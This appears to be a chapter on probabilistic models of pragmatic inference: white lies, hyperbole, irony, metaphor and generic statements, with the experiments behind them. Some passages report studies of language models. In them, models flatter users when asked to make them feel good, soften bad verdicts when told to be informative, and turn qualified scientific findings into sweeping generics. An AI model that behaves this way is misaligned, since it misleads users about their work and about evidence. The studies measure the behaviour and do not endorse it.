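An earlier version of the model had no separate weights for the three goals. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2017) tested it on 202 people, using a five-heart scale, in *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing*. When a performance deserved four or five hearts, people expected direct praise whatever the speaker's goal. When the speaker wanted to be kind, they expected some white lies, such as "amazing" for four hearts. For one or two hearts, they expected the most negation from a speaker who wanted to be both kind and informative. The fitted model explained 96 per cent of the variance, but it predicted hardly more negation from a speaker with both goals than from one who only wanted to be kind.

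The 2020 experiment tested the version with three weights on another 202 people. In a typical scenario, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. Participants saw how many hearts Ann thought it deserved and whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. They were not told that she might also care how she looked. They then chose what she would most likely say, picking "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and one of the four adjectives from another. Each person judged all twelve combinations of goal and rating.

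As the poems got worse, negation increased most when Ann wanted to be both informative and kind. The increase was much larger than when she wanted only to be informative. The difference from when she wanted only to be kind was smaller and less certain. Yoon and colleagues had preregistered their predictions and analysis, which matters because they had developed the model on a series of similar experiments.

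They used Bayes factors to compare the full model with versions that lacked one or two of the goals. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' likelihoods, each averaged over the values that model's parameters could take, so a model gets no advantage just from being flexible enough to fit any data.

| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor in favour of the full model |
|---|---|---|
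| inform, be kind, appear | 0.97 | – |
| inform, appear | 0.96 | 11 |
| inform, be kind | 0.92 | 25 |
| inform | 0.83 | 275 |
| any version without "inform" | 0.22–0.23 | 864 or more |

A log Bayes factor of 11 means that the data are about 69,000 times as probable under the full model, but the closest rival explains almost as much of the variance. The models differ where the theory predicts, in how a speaker with both goals describes poems worth no hearts. For these poems, only the full model predicted people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad".

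The fitted weights are harder to interpret. For a speaker with both goals, they were 0.36 on informing, 0.11 on kindness and 0.54 on appearance. This is not good evidence that people care five times as much about seeming considerate as about being considerate, because the kindness term counts hearts and the appearance term is the logarithm of a probability. Unexpectedly, the weight on appearance was highest, at 0.62, when Ann wanted only to be accurate.

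Whether indirectness needs a third goal is also unsettled. Carcassi and Franke's *How to handle the truth* (2023) derives indirectness from two goals, being truthful enough and being kind, by letting the speaker strategically choose both what content to convey and how to word it. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* adds a different influence, the speaker's sense of what people in her community usually say.

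Giving people only eight phrases to choose from may also exaggerate how often they use negation to be polite. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) let people and language models respond to the same scenarios in their own words. Of 1,248 replies, 527 gave a verdict with an adjective, and only 35 of those used negation. Many of the performances were good, so negation wouldn't be expected in those replies, but people who can say anything can also be polite in other ways, such as praising one line of the poem.

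### A good poem or a kind friend

The poet doesn't know his friend's w, so he has to infer it together with the quality of the poem, just as the customer inferred the mechanic's pay together with the state of her brake pads.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Talking with tact*, tested each half of this inference by telling people the other half. First, 35 people read what Bob had said about, for example, Ann's cake, and whether he wanted to be honest, nice or mean. They then judged how many of five hearts he really thought it deserved. They discounted his praise when he wanted to be nice, but took his "bad" as seriously as when he wanted to be honest. This fits a speaker with a high α, though the ratings for "bad" may simply have had little room to go lower. The model explained 91 per cent of the variance in the average judgements. Most of its errors occurred when Bob wanted to be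 mean. People took his "amazing" as a sign of a bad cake, presumably because they read it as sarcasm.

Another 45 people saw Bob's real opinion and his words, and rated how likely he was to have each motive. They rated him as more honest when his words matched his opinion and as nicer when his words were more positive. The model, in which niceness and meanness are exact opposites, explained 82 per cent of the variance in these ratings but missed an asymmetry. People thought a truthful "amazing" was both honest and nice, but a truthful "terrible" was honest and not especially mean.

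In ordinary life the listener knows neither half. Suppose the poet thinks his friend is equally likely to be frank (w = 0.9) or kind (w = 0.1), and she says "good". With α at 1 again, he should believe the following:

| Poem | Friend | Probability of "good" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | frank | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| good | kind | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| bad | frank | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| bad | kind | 0.62 | 0.26 |

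He can nearly rule out the combination of a bad poem and a frank friend, but the other three combinations remain plausible. The probability that the poem is good rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and the probability that she is kind rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Thinking harder about the word won't tell him which explanation is right, because a good poem and a kind friend each make it likely.

He could find out what she says about work whose quality he already knows. If she has told another poet to his face that his bad poem was bad, her "good" should raise our poet's belief to 0.75. If she praised that poem too, it should raise his belief to only 0.58. The other poet must have been present, since she has less reason to be kind about someone who isn't there. For the same reason, the best evidence may be what she tells a third person about our poet's own work. If she is always frank in private, hearing that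 she called it "good" there should raise his belief to 0.87.

A second friend's opinion also helps. If the second friend's kindness has no connection with the first's, two compliments raise his belief to 0.82. But if he has just lost his job, both friends may be kind for that reason. His bad luck is then a common cause of their reports, like the street lamp that all the neighbours relied on. If the friends are either both frank or both kind, his belief after two compliments is 0.76.

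### Fitting the model to language models

Language models give feedback on a great deal of writing, and researchers have begun to measure how they balance truth against kindness. On the eight-phrase task, Zhao and Hawkins found that GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.41, and those of the small Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11. Even the models closest to people sometimes softened a bad verdict when told only to inform. They also tended to choose a single phrase where people's choices varied. When the models wrote freely, human judges preferred their replies to people's in 66 per cent of comparisons. But the models hedged even in happy situations, where people were more likely to offer warmth or a compliment.

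Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the three-goal model to language models' replies, using a scale of one to five stars. They separately asked each language model which phrases were literally true of which ratings, as Yoon and colleagues had asked people. On replies held back from the fitting, the fitted model's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameter values picked at random, but its predicted probabilities were still typically off by about 0.17.

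Versions that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information, with a fitted w about 0.2 higher than that of versions that didn't. More reasoning made no further difference. But for OpenAI and Google, the two versions were different models, so something other than the reasoning may explain the gap. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the models' weights in the expected direction, but much further than they moved people's.

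Murthy and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, which is pleasing a user at the expense of the truth. They expected it to appear as a high weight on looking kind and little weight on either informing or actually benefiting the listener. All three companies' models showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. Because the models were told to flatter, this doesn't show that they do so by default. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing the method on models that developers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

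They then followed two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, through training on preferences between answers. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. A data set that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than one that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, but the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the training method.

Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures may not apply to current ones. To judge how far to trust a model's praise, a user can run the poet's test by submitting a poem she knows is bad, saying that she wrote it, and seeing whether the model calls it good.

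## Exaggeration and irony

The friend who calls a bad poem good hopes the poet will believe her, but a man who says "This kettle cost 10,000 dollars" usually expects nobody to believe him. His listeners understand that he paid far less and still thinks it was too much, so his false statement misleads no one.

The basic RSA model can't produce this interpretation. Its speaker never says anything false, so a pragmatic listener who hears "10,000" concludes that the kettle cost $10,000, however absurd that price is. The politeness model allows white lies because its speakers can use words loosely, but that looseness wouldn't let "10,000" describe a price of $50 or explain how listeners know that the man is annoyed.

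### Conveying a feeling instead of a price

In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) add two things to the model. The speaker now has a feeling about the price, and he may want to convey the price, the feeling or both. His topic, which linguists call the question under discussion, is whichever of these he wants to convey. The listener has to infer the topic.

If s is the price, a the feeling and t the topic, the speaker's utility is

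U(u, s, a, t) = ln L₀(t(s, a) | u) − C(u)

where t(s, a) is the part of the truth that the topic covers. The literal listener believes the stated price and guesses the feeling from it. The speaker loses nothing by misleading him about anything outside the topic. The pragmatic listener adds up the possible topics, each weighted by its probability:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(t) × S₁(u | s, a, t)

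Suppose a kettle costs either $50, with a prior probability of 0.999, or $10,000, with a prior probability of 0.001. A buyer is annoyed with probability 0.1 at the low price and 0.99 at the high one. He is equally likely to be talking about the price or his feeling about it, α is 1, and the model ignores the effort of speaking.

A speaker whose topic is the price states it truthfully. If his topic is his feeling and he is annoyed, "10,000" would make the literal listener 99 per cent sure of his annoyance, and "50" only 10 per cent sure. He therefore says "10,000" with probability 0.99/(0.99 + 0.1), or 0.91. If he isn't annoyed, the probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or 0.01. Averaging over the two topics gives the fourth column:

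| Price | Annoyed | Prior | Probability of "10,000" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | yes | 0.0999 | 0.454 | 0.885 |
| $50 | no | 0.8991 | 0.0055 | 0.096 |
| $10,000 | yes | 0.00099 | 0.954 | 0.018 |
| $10,000 | no | 0.00001 | 0.505 | 0.0001 |

The listener assigns a probability of 0.98 to the kettle having cost $50 and 0.90 to the speaker being annoyed. The remark multiplies the odds of annoyance by about 83 and the odds of a $10,000 price by about 19, so it is better evidence of the speaker's mood than of the price.

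The model needs both additions. Kao and colleagues show that a listener who assumes that the speaker's topic is always the price takes every number literally, even if the listener knows that high prices annoy people.

### How people interpret prices

Kao and colleagues tested the model on electric kettles, watches and laptops, with prices from about $50 to about $10,000. To measure the priors, they asked 30 people how likely someone was to buy each item at each price, and 30 people how likely a buyer was to think it expensive at that price. In the main experiment, 120 people read scenarios in which, for example, Bob has bought a watch, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Bob answers with a price. Participants then rated how likely it was that the item had actually cost various amounts.

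The less plausible the stated price was for the item, the more readily people took it as an exaggeration. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, but Kao and colleagues had first flattened the predictions because people avoid the ends of a rating scale. They say they multiplied every probability by a fitted number, 0.25, and rescaled. That would change nothing, so presumably they raised each probability to the power of 0.25. If so, the 0.98 in the kettle example would become 0.73. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the model ranks the interpretations correctly than that its probabilities are right. The friend's question invited Bob to talk about his feelings, so people might exaggerate less, or suspect exaggeration less, in other conversations.

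In another experiment, 160 people learned both the real price and what the buyer had said. For the same real price, they thought a buyer who exaggerated was more likely to find the item expensive than one who told the truth. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.78. The ratings were noisy, so even a perfect model would not have reached 1.

The experiments also covered rounding, a milder kind of inaccuracy. People take a round number such as 50 as approximate and a sharp one such as 51 as exact. To explain this, Kao and colleagues let the speaker's topic be either the exact price or the price to the nearest ten, and penalised the speaker more for using sharp numbers. With the penalties they fitted, a speaker who cares only about the approximate price says "50" about 11 times as often as "51", whichever is true. If the two prices are equally likely, and so are the two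 topics, the probability that the price is exactly 50 when the speaker says "50" is 0.68, and the probability that it is exactly 51 when the speaker says "51" is 0.93. In the experiment, people favoured the exact reading significantly more for sharp numbers than for round ones.

### A sincere claim that sounds exaggerated

The listener can recognise an exaggeration only if he knows what things cost. With the figures for the kettle, he will think a price of $10,000 more likely than not only if he gave it a probability of at least 5 per cent before hearing the remark. Someone who knows little about antique teapots might give that price a probability of 10 per cent, and the same remark would raise it to 68 per cent.

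A man who really did pay $10,000 for a kettle therefore has trouble getting anyone to believe it. Suppose a friend is helping him fill in an insurance form, and she is 99 per cent sure that his topic is the price. Her belief that he paid $10,000 still rises only to 0.50, because the chance that the buyer of a $50 kettle would complain by saying "10,000" here is about one in a thousand, as high as the prior probability of a $10,000 price. Whether to believe other improbable reports depended on the same comparison.

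A sharp number helps him a little, since someone who only wants to complain has less reason to use one. Suppose half of the very expensive kettles cost $10,000 and half cost $10,001, and the topic is again equally likely to be the price or the feeling. With the fitted costs, the probability that he paid about that much is 0.06 if he says "10,001" and 0.01 if he says "10,000". In practice he would say that he wasn't exaggerating, or show the receipt, but the model can't represent either because its speakers can only name prices.

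### Metaphor

The same approach works for some metaphors. *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding* (Kao, Bergen and Goodman, 2014) models a speaker who says "John is a shark" because a literal listener would take John for an actual shark and so conclude that he is scary. The pragmatic listener is almost certain that John is a person, so he concludes that John is a scary person. In an experiment with 32 animals, calling a man scary made people think only that he was scary, while calling him a shark also made them more confident that he had a shark's other typical traits. Mayn and Demberg (2022), in *Pragmatics of Metaphor Revisited*, found that listeners infer how much of a trait the man has as well as whether he has it. Listeners may also take the metaphor to be about a different trait from the one asked about. When someone asked whether John was weak and the answer was "He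 is a sloth", people took it to mean that he was lazy, presumably because a speaker who meant "weak" would have picked a more obvious animal.

### Why irony needs a second kind of feeling

In verbal irony, a speaker says the opposite of what she means, such as "The weather is terrible" on a perfect day. The kettle model can't explain this if the only feelings it includes are pleasure and displeasure. A speaker who is pleased with the weather gains nothing by calling it terrible, because a literal listener would conclude that she was displeased.

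*Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (Kao and Goodman, 2015) adds a second dimension of feeling. Psychologists distinguish valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, from arousal, which is how intense it is. People feel strongly about both terrible and amazing weather, so calling a perfect day "terrible" still truthfully conveys that the speaker feels strongly. The listener can see the weather and infer that the feeling is pleasant.

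Suppose the view makes amazing weather likely, and the speaker can say "terrible", "ok" or "amazing". The probability that she is pleased is 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 in the three kinds of weather, and the probability that she feels strongly is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. If all topics are equally likely and α is 1, the listener should believe the following:

| | Terrible | Ok | Amazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| before she speaks | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
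| after "terrible", if the topic is weather or valence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| after "terrible", if it may also be arousal | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| after "ok", with all three topics | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The bottom row shows that the listener uses her words as well as the view. Kao and Goodman made the same check in their simulations.

The experiments used nine photographs of weather: three sunny, three cloudy, and three of rain or snow. In one, 49 people judged how someone looking at each view would rate the weather and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions. Valence accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the emotion ratings and arousal for 14 per cent. In another experiment, 59 people saw the same views with a remark such as "The weather is terrible!" and judged what the speaker really thought and felt. Their average irony rating for that remark was 0.90 with one of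 the sunny views and 0.15 with one of the bad-weather views.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers. The bottom row is an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the answers.

| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ignores the words and uses the view | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
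| valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Much of the model's success comes from the view of the weather, which predicts people's answers fairly well without any theory of irony. Adding arousal hardly improves the predictions about the weather. The best evidence for including arousal is the rise from 0.79 to 0.96 for valence, which a listener most needs to get right when a remark is ironic. However, Kao and Goodman chose the topic probabilities to fit these same answers, so the model still needs a test on new data.

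### Echo and pretence

Grice explained irony as an open violation of the maxim of truthfulness, from which the listener infers the opposite. Critics objected that this doesn't explain why a speaker would say the opposite of what she means. Kao and Goodman answer that the false word conveys how strongly she feels. But "amazing" conveys this equally well and is also true. In the example, on a perfect day, a speaker whose topic is arousal says "terrible" as often as "amazing", and over all three topics she calls amazing weather terrible 15 per cent of the time. Real people surely do this much less often, and when they do, they seem to have a further reason.

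*The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) compares two other theories of irony. On the echo theory, proposed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson in 1981, an ironic speaker repeats a thought or remark that she attributes to someone else, and distances herself from it. Suppose Bill promised sunshine for a picnic and it is pouring. When Ann says "Lovely weather", she is echoing Bill's forecast to mock it. On the pretence theory, set out in *On the pretense theory of irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984), Ann is pretending to be a foolish person talking to someone who doesn't know better, and she intends her real audience to recognise the pretence. Defenders of the echo theory replied that pretence may describe parody but doesn't fit many kinds of irony.

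Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model captures neither idea. Their experiment also can't distinguish between the theories, because nobody in it had made a forecast. A better test would show everyone the same rain but tell only half of them that Bill had promised sunshine. If the people who knew about the promise were much quicker to hear irony in "Lovely weather", a model based only on feelings and the visible weather would be incomplete.

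### Inferring the figure of speech

In *(RSA)²*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) object that listeners often can't tell why someone is speaking figuratively. If a pupil fails a test and a teacher tells a colleague, "This one is really sharp", the teacher might be frustrated, trying to be funny, or checking whether the colleague is listening. The listener in their model therefore infers which figure of speech the speaker is using, such as hyperbole or irony, without needing to know the motive.

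On the price data, the probabilities from Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' model differed from people's by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.044 for Kao and colleagues' model. On the weather data, the average difference was 0.123 for the new model and 0.128 for a model based on feelings. This small advantage is weak evidence for the new model, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues trained part of it on some of the same data and gave it people's own ratings of how ironic each remark was. They also assume what Kao and colleagues were trying to explain. They define hyperbole as stating a price well above the real one, and their model doesn't explain why anyone would do that or how the listener knows that the speaker is annoyed. It may still be more practical where nobody can list the possible motives.

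Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also combined their model with small language models and tested it on 25 ironic remarks and 25 sincere ones. On its own, the language model gave the correct reading of the ironic remarks an average probability of 0.48. Combining the two raised this above 0.8, but the best version's average for sincere remarks was 0.77, down from 0.95. The language model now overestimated the chance of irony, giving sincerity an average probability of only 0.55 when a remark was sincere. Most of the benefit from the pragmatic listener came from the language model's expectations about what people in each situation were likely to mean. Reasoning about what else the speaker could have said added little.

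### Language models and the price of a kettle

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, on the kettle, watch and laptop scenarios. The models mostly took prices too literally, and their answers correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. They also treated round numbers like "50" as more exact than numbers like "51", the opposite of how people read them.

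The language models estimated how likely each price was, and these estimates correlated with people's at about 0.9. Their estimates of how expensive buyers would find each price correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.97. When Tsvilodub and colleagues put both sets of estimates into the equations of Kao and colleagues, the results correlated with people's interpretations at more than 0.9. The estimates therefore contained the information needed to recognise the exaggerations, but the models didn't use it when asked directly.

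Showing the models a worked example about a toaster, with reasoning based on the RSA model, raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. A shorter example, with only the observation that toasters don't normally cost $1,000, raised them to between 0.60 and 0.77. The comparison may not be fair because, as printed, the question in the full example was whether the buyer thought the toaster was expensive, while the question in the shorter one was about its price, as in the test.

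## General statements such as "mosquitoes carry malaria"

Sentences such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", which linguists call generics, make a claim about a kind of thing without specifying how many of its members it applies to. Very few mosquitoes carry malaria, but the sentence gives listeners no number to correct, unlike an exaggerated price for a kettle.

No fixed percentage separates the generics people accept from those they reject. "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" doesn't, though only female robins lay eggs. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that "Books are paperbacks" seems wrong, although more than 80 per cent of books are. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* gives a similar example, "Germans are right-handed".

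### Accepting a little and inferring a lot

In *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) used invented animals so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one task, participants learned what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers, then judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. In another, participants read the sentence and estimated the percentage.

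People accepted the sentence "lorches have purple feathers" over a wide range of percentages, even when only 10 or 30 per cent of lorches had them. When they were given only the sentence, they thought that nearly all lorches had purple feathers. In an example from Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), someone who hears that parrots carry the disease psittacosis would reasonably assume that at least most parrots have it.

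A traveller who has seen purple feathers on one lorch in ten may say that lorches have purple feathers, and his listener may then believe that nearly all of them do. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) mention that this gap between what the speaker saw and what the listener believes might help explain how stereotypes spread.

### A threshold that nobody states

The word "most" means that prevalence, the share of a kind that has the property, is above a half. Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, propose that a generic also means that prevalence is above some threshold, but the listener doesn't know which. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a prevalence of 0.3 is above three tenths of them. In general, the probability that a prevalence of x makes the generic true is x. Bayes' theorem then gives

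P(x | generic) = P(x) × x / m

where P(x) is the listener's prior for a prevalence of x, and m is the mean of that prior. The division by m makes the probabilities add up to 1, because the sum of P(x) × x over all prevalences is the mean.

If the listener thinks every prevalence equally likely beforehand, the prior mean m is a half and the posterior density at prevalence x is 2x. The expected prevalence is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or two thirds. For any prior, the expected prevalence after the generic is m plus the prior's variance divided by m. A generic therefore raises the listener's expected prevalence most when the property is much more common in some kinds than in others.

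To predict whether people will accept a generic, Tessler and Goodman model a speaker who chooses between saying it and staying silent. Like other RSA speakers, she prefers whichever option leads the listener to give the truth a higher probability. Silence leaves the true prevalence with its prior probability, and the generic multiplies that probability by x/m. She therefore prefers the generic when x is greater than m, and says it with probability

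(x/m)^α / ((x/m)^α + 1)

The table uses an α of 2.47, the value that Tessler and Goodman fitted to people's judgements. The prevalences and means are only illustrative.

| Generic | Prevalence (x) | Prior mean (m) | x/m | Probability that she says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.997 |
| Robins lay eggs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| Robins are female | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
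| Kangaroos have spots | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Malaria is rare in mosquitoes but ten times rarer in the average animal, so "mosquitoes carry malaria" is informative. About half of almost every kind of animal is female, so "robins are female" is uninformative, though the model doesn't make it false. This fits the data, in which people's judgements of "robins are female" were split about evenly.

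The model can also reproduce the gap that Cimpian and colleagues found. Suppose that out of 100 kinds of bird, 90 have no purple feathers. In one kind 10 per cent of birds have them, in another 30 per cent, and in each of the remaining eight 95 per cent. The prior mean prevalence is 8 per cent, so the speaker prefers the generic to silence even at a prevalence of 10 per cent. But a listener who hears the generic should expect a prevalence of 92 per cent, because if any birds of a kind have purple feathers, usually nearly all of them do.

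This result depends on the speaker's goal. She wants the listener to give the exact prevalence a higher probability, regardless of how far off his best estimate is. If she wanted his estimate to be as close as possible to the truth, she would say that lorches have purple feathers only if at least about half of them did. At 30 per cent, her silence would leave him with an estimate of 8 per cent, which is much closer than the 92 per cent he would estimate if she spoke.

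### How well the model fits

In Tessler and Goodman's first test, 96 people agreed or disagreed with 30 generics about animals. In another experiment, 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property, and these estimates supplied both the prevalences and the priors. The table shows how much of the variation in agreement each model explained.

| Model | Variance explained |
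|---|---|
| prevalence alone | 0.51 |
| prevalence and cue validity | 0.73 |
| speaker with the best fixed threshold | 0.93 |
| speaker with an unknown threshold | 0.998 |

Cue validity is the probability that an animal with the property belongs to the kind, such as the probability that an egg-laying animal is a robin. By Bayes' theorem, it equals x/m times the kind's share of all animals. This probability is low for robins because many other birds lay eggs. The second model therefore predicted that 68 per cent of people would accept "Robins lay eggs", but 94 per cent did.

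The fixed-threshold model could distinguish only good, bad and indifferent sentences. It predicted 90 per cent agreement for both "Tigers eat people" and "Peacocks have beautiful feathers", but people's agreement was 69 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second.

The figure of 0.998 measures how well the model fits these sentences, not how well it would predict new ones. Tessler and Goodman estimated the priors, the prevalences and α from both sets of answers together, though they checked that this hardly changed the estimated prevalences. Participants seem to have thought malaria far more common in mosquitoes than it is, since "mosquitoes carry malaria" was among the sentences with estimated prevalences between 16 and 64 per cent. The model's success with this sentence is therefore weak evidence that it works for a prevalence of 1 per cent.

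In two further studies, Tessler and Goodman set the relevant quantities themselves. In one, they told people how often someone had done something and asked whether they accepted a sentence such as "John runs". In the other, they changed what people believed about the effects of herbs in general before asking them to judge "Herb X makes animals sleepy". They report that people's judgments agreed very strongly with the model in both. These are better tests than the one with familiar animals, which could show only a correlation.

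### Accidents, rules and paperbacks

The truth of some generics seems to depend little on how often something has happened. The linguist Ariel Cohen gives the example of Mary, whose office job is to handle the mail from Antarctica. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" is true even if none has ever arrived. In another of his examples, all nine US Supreme Court justices happen to have even social security numbers, yet "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" sounds false.

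Tessler and Goodman reply that prevalence in their model means what the speaker expects of the next case. If a letter came from Antarctica, Mary would probably handle it, and the next justice is as likely to have an odd number as an even one. This explains the sentence about Mary well but the one about the justices only in part, because with x and m both at 0.5 the model predicts indifference, whereas the sentence strikes people as false. "Germans are right-handed" raises the same problem, because Germans are right-handed about as often as anyone else.

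"Books are paperbacks" is even harder for the model to explain. Magazines, newspapers and other things that people read are hardly ever paperbacks, so a listener who compared books with them would have a low m, and the model would predict that people accept the sentence. To predict that people reject it, the model would need an m above 0.8, and it is hard to think of a natural comparison that would give one. The choice of which kinds to compare affects this model as much as the list of alternative sentences affects the inference from "some" to "not all".

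### Striking and characteristic properties

Leslie explains these cases by the content of the property. People accept a generic even when few members of the kind have the property, if it is characteristic of the kind, such as how an animal reproduces, or striking, meaning that one would want to be warned about it. For other properties, people accept the generic only if nearly every member has the property.

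Her theory also requires that the exceptions merely lack the property, rather than have a competing one. Male robins don't lay eggs, but they have no other way of reproducing, so they don't count against "Robins lay eggs". They do count against "Robins are female" because they are male, just as hardbacks count against "Books are paperbacks".

*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* gives a plausible reason for treating danger differently. Failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. The experiments by Cimpian and colleagues also support Leslie here, since people accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than generics about neutral ones.

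Tessler and Goodman answer that danger could have this effect within their model. Most animals don't maul children, so m is very low for mauling, and even a rare habit can exceed it. Experiments from 1978 suggest that people may also overestimate how common dangerous properties are, which would raise x. Tessler and Goodman don't try to separate these two explanations experimentally.

How much a theory must rely on danger also depends on how it compares x with m. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes subtracting the prevalence in other kinds instead of dividing by it. With the figures in the table of examples, subtraction gives 0.3 for laying eggs in robins but only 0.009 for malaria in mosquitoes, barely more than the zero for being female. A theory based on that difference therefore needs something else, such as danger, to explain why people accept the malaria sentence.

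*The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments with invented generics. People were more willing to accept a generic when it described something dangerous, though earlier research may have overestimated this effect. In a separate survey, people were less willing than expected to accept some of the standard examples from the literature.

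Leslie's theory handles the paperbacks example better, but it predicts only whether a generic is true or false. The share of people who agreed with each of the 30 sentences about animals ranged from almost none to almost all, and her theory gives no numbers to compare with those shares.

### When scientists write in generics

Scientists often report their results in generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* describes a search for such statements in the titles, abstracts and research highlights of 1,149 psychology papers. According to *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), many scientists use generics even when their samples are too small or unrepresentative to justify such broad claims.

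The threshold model suggests one way this could mislead readers. Suppose experts think that drugs of a certain type help 10, 20 or 30 per cent of patients, each equally likely. If a trial shows that a new drug of this type helps 30 per cent, an expert can reasonably write "The drug helps patients", since 30 per cent is above the mean of 20. Another expert who reads this should expect the drug to help about 23 per cent of patients, while a reader with no idea how well such drugs work should expect it to help 67 per cent.

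Peters and colleagues compared how different readers interpret scientific conclusions. They recruited 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The people and the models all rated 18 one-sentence conclusions on five-point scales. A third of the conclusions were generics, a third were in the past tense, and a third contained "might" or "the study suggests".

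The table shows how each group's ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's, in points on the scale. Generalisability is how widely the finding applies, ranging from only the people in the study to all people.

| Group | Generalisability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

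When a conclusion changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists lowered their generalisability ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 points more. This counts against the idea that experts read generics more narrowly because they take the usual qualifications for granted, since adding the qualifications should then make little difference to them. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts are more alert to overgeneralisation in their own fields. But they did not measure what participants already knew about each finding, so differences in priors may explain part of the gap. The generalisability scale also doesn't show whether someone believed a broad claim or only recognised that it was broad.

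Across all groups, the past tense lowered generalisability by 0.36 points and raised credibility by 0.05, so scientists need not worry that avoiding generics will make readers believe them less. But the past tense may not prevent misunderstanding, because laypeople still read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than the experts did. Stating the share of patients who improved would leave readers less to guess.

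Language models may add to the problem when they summarise research. Peters and colleagues cite Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), who found that models' summaries often replaced qualified claims with generics. In their own study, Peters and colleagues asked people and models which of four wordings best reported a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Only 6 per cent of people chose the generic, and 64 per cent chose "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often because that wording was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to people, choosing "This study suggests" 56 per cent of the time.

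The high ratings are not necessarily mistakes. DeepSeek often justified its answers by citing related findings, and a model trained on more of the literature could be justified in rating a conclusion highly. But even a well-supported conclusion can leave out how much an effect varies between people. Both models date from 2025, and the study did not check whether the models that rated generics higher also used more of them in their summaries.

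## How people weigh testimony and advice

The earlier formulas give the amount by which a report should change a listener's belief. To measure how far people really change their minds, psychologists use the judge–advisor task. A participant, the "judge", estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise her own. Her score, the weight of advice, is the share of the gap that she closes:

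weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates 400 kilometres, the advisor says 500 and the judge settles on 430, the weight of the advice is 30/100, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. This measure is unreliable when the two estimates start close together. If the advisor had said 402, a change of one kilometre would have given a weight of 0.5.

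### Favouring one's own estimate

In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger described people's tendency to give their own estimates more weight than other people's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In 2009 Jack Soll and Richard Larrick put the typical weight of advice at about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. It also found signs that some studies with low weights were never published, so the true average may be lower.

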